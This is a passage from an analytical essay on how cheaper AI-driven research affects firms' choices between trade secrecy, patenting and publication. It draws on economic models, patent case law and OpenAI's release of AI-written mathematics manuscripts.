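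The fall in B can outweigh the rise in λ. Suppose five rivals each have h = 0.2, so λ is 1 and the secret is worth 0.91 years of profit. B is one year's profit, so the company publishes. Then research becomes cheaper and h doubles, which raises λ to 2 and reduces the secret's value to 0.48 years of profit. If B has fallen to 0.4 years of profit, the company keeps the method secret, even though it expects the secret to last half as long. More generally, if r + λ doubles, a company that was undecided will publish only if B has fallen by less than half.

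The incentive to publish also depends on whose research becomes cheaper. Suppose a company has ten rivals with h = 0.05 each, so λ is 0.5. If research becomes three times as fast for all ten, λ rises to 1.5, and a company with B equal to one year's profit should publish. If it becomes three times as fast only for the one rival with comparable models and computing, λ rises only to 0.6, and the company should keep its secret. The leading companies have unreleased models and can afford the largest tests, so the second case may be more realistic for methods that need testing at scale.

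The formula probably makes publishing look slightly too attractive, because it assumes the first rediscovery wipes out the profit. Two companies that know a method can both keep it from everyone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did for a time with the method behind o1. On the other hand, a better method may soon replace the secret one. That favours publishing because it shortens how long secrecy is valuable, much as a higher λ would.

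### If a rival might patent it first

Frequent rediscovery can also make patents more attractive. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka argue in *Secrecy versus patenting* (2007) that if several firms are likely to make the same discovery, a firm must usually choose between patenting it and letting a competitor patent it. A patent can then be worth having even if it protects the invention less well than secrecy would.

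They illustrate this with two firms that must each decide before knowing whether the other has succeeded. Suppose a secret has an 80% chance of not leaking, and a patent has a 60% chance of keeping others out. If both firms keep the same secret, each earns a quarter of what one would earn alone. If both apply for the patent, each has an even chance of getting it. Under their formulas, a firm that has made the discovery then earns, on average, the following share of the full profit.

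| The firm's choice | The rival's choice, if it succeeds | 20% chance that the rival succeeds | 80% chance that the rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secrecy | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Patent | Secrecy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Secrecy | Patent | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Patent | Patent | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A firm does better to keep a method secret if its rival will probably fail to find it, and to patent the method if the rival will probably succeed. This holds whatever the rival would do with the method. Cheap research makes the rival more likely to succeed, so it could revive the disclosure bargain by leading firms to patent methods they would otherwise have hidden.

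In the full model, with many firms and many ideas, patents can increase both research and disclosure. But in a middle range of patent strength, some firms patent and others keep secrets. Strengthening patents within this range leads more firms to patent but does not increase their research.

The argument depends on rivals' patents being a real threat. In *Simultaneous Model of Innovation, Secrecy, and Patent Policy* (2006), Kultti and colleagues oppose letting independent inventors keep using a method that somebody else has patented, because firms would then have less reason to patent their own inventions. A company that uses a patented training method only in its own data centre already has some of that freedom, because the patent's owner would struggle to detect the infringement.

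Their model also leaves out defensive publication, which costs less than a patent application. So if cheap research did make rival patents a serious danger, defensive publications would be at least as likely to increase as patents. The public would learn the method either way, and with a defensive publication people could also use it.

*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (Mosel, 2012) provides some indirect evidence on the choice between patents and secrecy. Mosel combined simultaneous discovery and the cost of patenting with Anton and Yao's theory that firms keep their largest inventions secret, then tested the combination on a survey of firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 European countries. Firms with a product that was new to the market were more likely to have patented than firms whose product was new only to them, except in information and communication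 technology. Patenting first rose and then fell with the size of an innovation, measured by its share of sales.

Both results fit the combined theory, in which firms keep small inventions secret to save fees and, where patents are weak, keep the largest ones secret to avoid helping imitators. But the survey covered only products, and it tested how patenting varies with the size of an invention, not whether firms patent more when they expect rivals to make the same discovery.

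### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fell into 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

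Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average, about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. If its failures used as much computing as its successes, each success took about 32 hours in total. A mathematician might have spent years on one of these problems.

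Discovery was therefore cheap, and OpenAI published. This fits the publishing condition but is an easy test of it. OpenAI cannot patent a theorem and would have trouble making money by being the only company to know one, so π is close to zero. The benefit of publishing was large, because the manuscripts advertised what the model could do. OpenAI would probably have published them no matter how long it expected to be able to keep them secret.

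A method for building such a model is worth far more as a secret, and OpenAI did not publish the method or release the model. TechSpot reports that researchers objected. A harder test of the premise would be a case in which a leading company published a profitable training method because it expected competitors to find it within months.

An abundance of such manuscripts can also reduce the credit for a discovery. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the manuscripts had "annihilated" his research field and warned of the effect on research careers, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026). If a paper does less for a career, researchers may ask for less extra pay to give up publishing, which would make it cheaper for companies to restrict.

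### Checking and attention

When results are plentiful, readers have to decide which are correct and which are worth their time. In mathematics, computers can help check correctness. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and has funded efforts to verify the others. But proof-checking software cannot identify which of the 372 results will matter to other mathematicians.

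On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Times Higher Education*.

The limit makes publishing slightly harder for a prolific researcher, who may now have to wait or combine several results in one paper. It hardly affects a large company, which has many employees who can submit and can also post papers on its own website. OpenAI posted its manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The limit could even earn researchers more credit for each paper if readers come to expect them to submit only their best work.

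Nobody has a quick way to check a training method. A reader could test a hundred newly published optimisers on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Computing for large-scale tests is scarce, so a company's most valuable secret may be its list of which methods passed and failed at full scale. The company could let its researchers publish many ideas but withhold that list, and competitors would still have to repeat the most expensive part of its research.

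By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a method it has already used in a successful large model gives its rivals much more than the formula, because they also learn that the method is worth using and can skip the tests. This gives leading companies a reason to be more secretive than universities about the same idea, since a university that has tried it only on small models has less to reveal.

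### What counts as obvious when research is cheap

US law denies a patent if the invention would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Under the same statute, how the invention was made does not matter. A non-obvious method that an AI model found in three hours is therefore no less patentable than one that took a researcher three years.

But AI may change what an ordinary researcher finds obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court said that an invention may be obvious if skilled people had a reason to try a limited number of predictable options. If every dye chemist has an AI model that proposes forty metal salts and predicts which will work, a patent on the successful salt becomes harder to defend. If nobody could have predicted the result, the invention may still count as non-obvious, even if the tests were cheap.

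The legal test also refers to ordinary skill, which presumably means skill with the tools that people in the field commonly use. A company with an unreleased model could find methods that are not obvious to researchers without one. If it patented them shortly before similar models became common, it could stop others for 20 years from using methods they could soon have found in an afternoon.

When several people make the same invention at nearly the same time, US courts can treat this as evidence that the invention was obvious. This weakens the mechanism that Kultti and colleagues describe, because a high chance of rediscovery gives a company more reason to fear a rival's patent but also makes that patent more likely to fail in court.

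In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court said the obviousness test was meant to weed out inventions that people would have devised or disclosed without the incentive of a patent. On that view, patents should become rarer when discovery is cheap, because the public gives up more by granting one than it gets. The reasoning is strongest for methods that somebody would soon have published, and weaker for those that every discoverer would have kept secret, since a patent might have been the only way to get them disclosed.

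The skill of the reader also affects how much a patent must teach. If skilled people have AI models that write code and run hundreds of experiments overnight, an inventor can meet the enablement requirement with less detail. Better tools could therefore lead to fewer patents on algorithms, with less information in each one.

When AI does the research, it can also be hard to say who invented the method. The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor under US law. A researcher who designs the experiments and recognises the solution probably qualifies. Someone who types one prompt asking for a better optimiser might not. Without a human inventor, a company could not patent the method and could only keep it secret or publish it.

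### Whether secrecy does less harm

The *Kewanee* majority thought a secret harms society mainly by delaying the spread of knowledge and making others repeat the search for it. If others can repeat the search quickly and cheaply, both harms should shrink. How much they shrink depends on who can repeat the search.

Suppose ten companies would each save $1 million a year by using a secret method. Five can afford to test methods at scale, and they rediscover it after four years on average, at a cost of $2 million each. The other five have to wait ten years for somebody to publish it. Now suppose research becomes four times as fast and costs a quarter as much, but only for the first five companies.

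| Cost of secrecy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the five companies that can test at scale | $20 million | $5 million |
| Their repeated research | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Delay for the five that cannot | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $80 million | $57.5 million |

The harm from this one secret falls by 28%, and companies that cannot afford the tests bear 87% of what remains. If cheap research also doubles the number of secret methods, the total harm rises to $115 million, though society could still be better off because it has twice as many discoveries.

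The example probably exaggerates the loss to the poorest companies. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many of the best methods do little for a company that trains only small models, so it loses little by not knowing them. Secrecy most hurts companies that can pay for one large training run but not for the many experiments needed to learn how to do it well.

Repeated research has benefits too. In Kultti and colleagues' model, when only one firm has an innovation, it charges a monopoly price and consumers get a quarter of the benefit they would get under competition. A second firm that makes the same discovery brings the price down. Firms in the model therefore do too little research, even though some of it is duplicated. Kultti and colleagues warn that this result can change under other assumptions about costs and competition. Publication would also let a second firm compete, without paying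 for a second search, but firms that expected to have to publish might do less research.

Rediscovery also does not always inform the public. If five companies each find the same method and all keep it secret, none has an advantage over the other four, but university researchers and smaller companies still don't know it. The *Kewanee* argument is strongest when the next inventor publishes or patents, and the leading AI companies increasingly do neither for their most valuable methods.

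Finally, secrecy delays the inventions that other people would have built on the secret one, as the wartime secrecy orders seem to have done. When research is cheap, secrets don't last as long, but people could have done more with the method in that time. If all research becomes five times as fast, a secret that lasts a fifth as long blocks about the same number of follow-up inventions. If follow-up work gets faster for everybody but only a few companies can afford to rediscover the original method, each secret will block more follow-up work than before.
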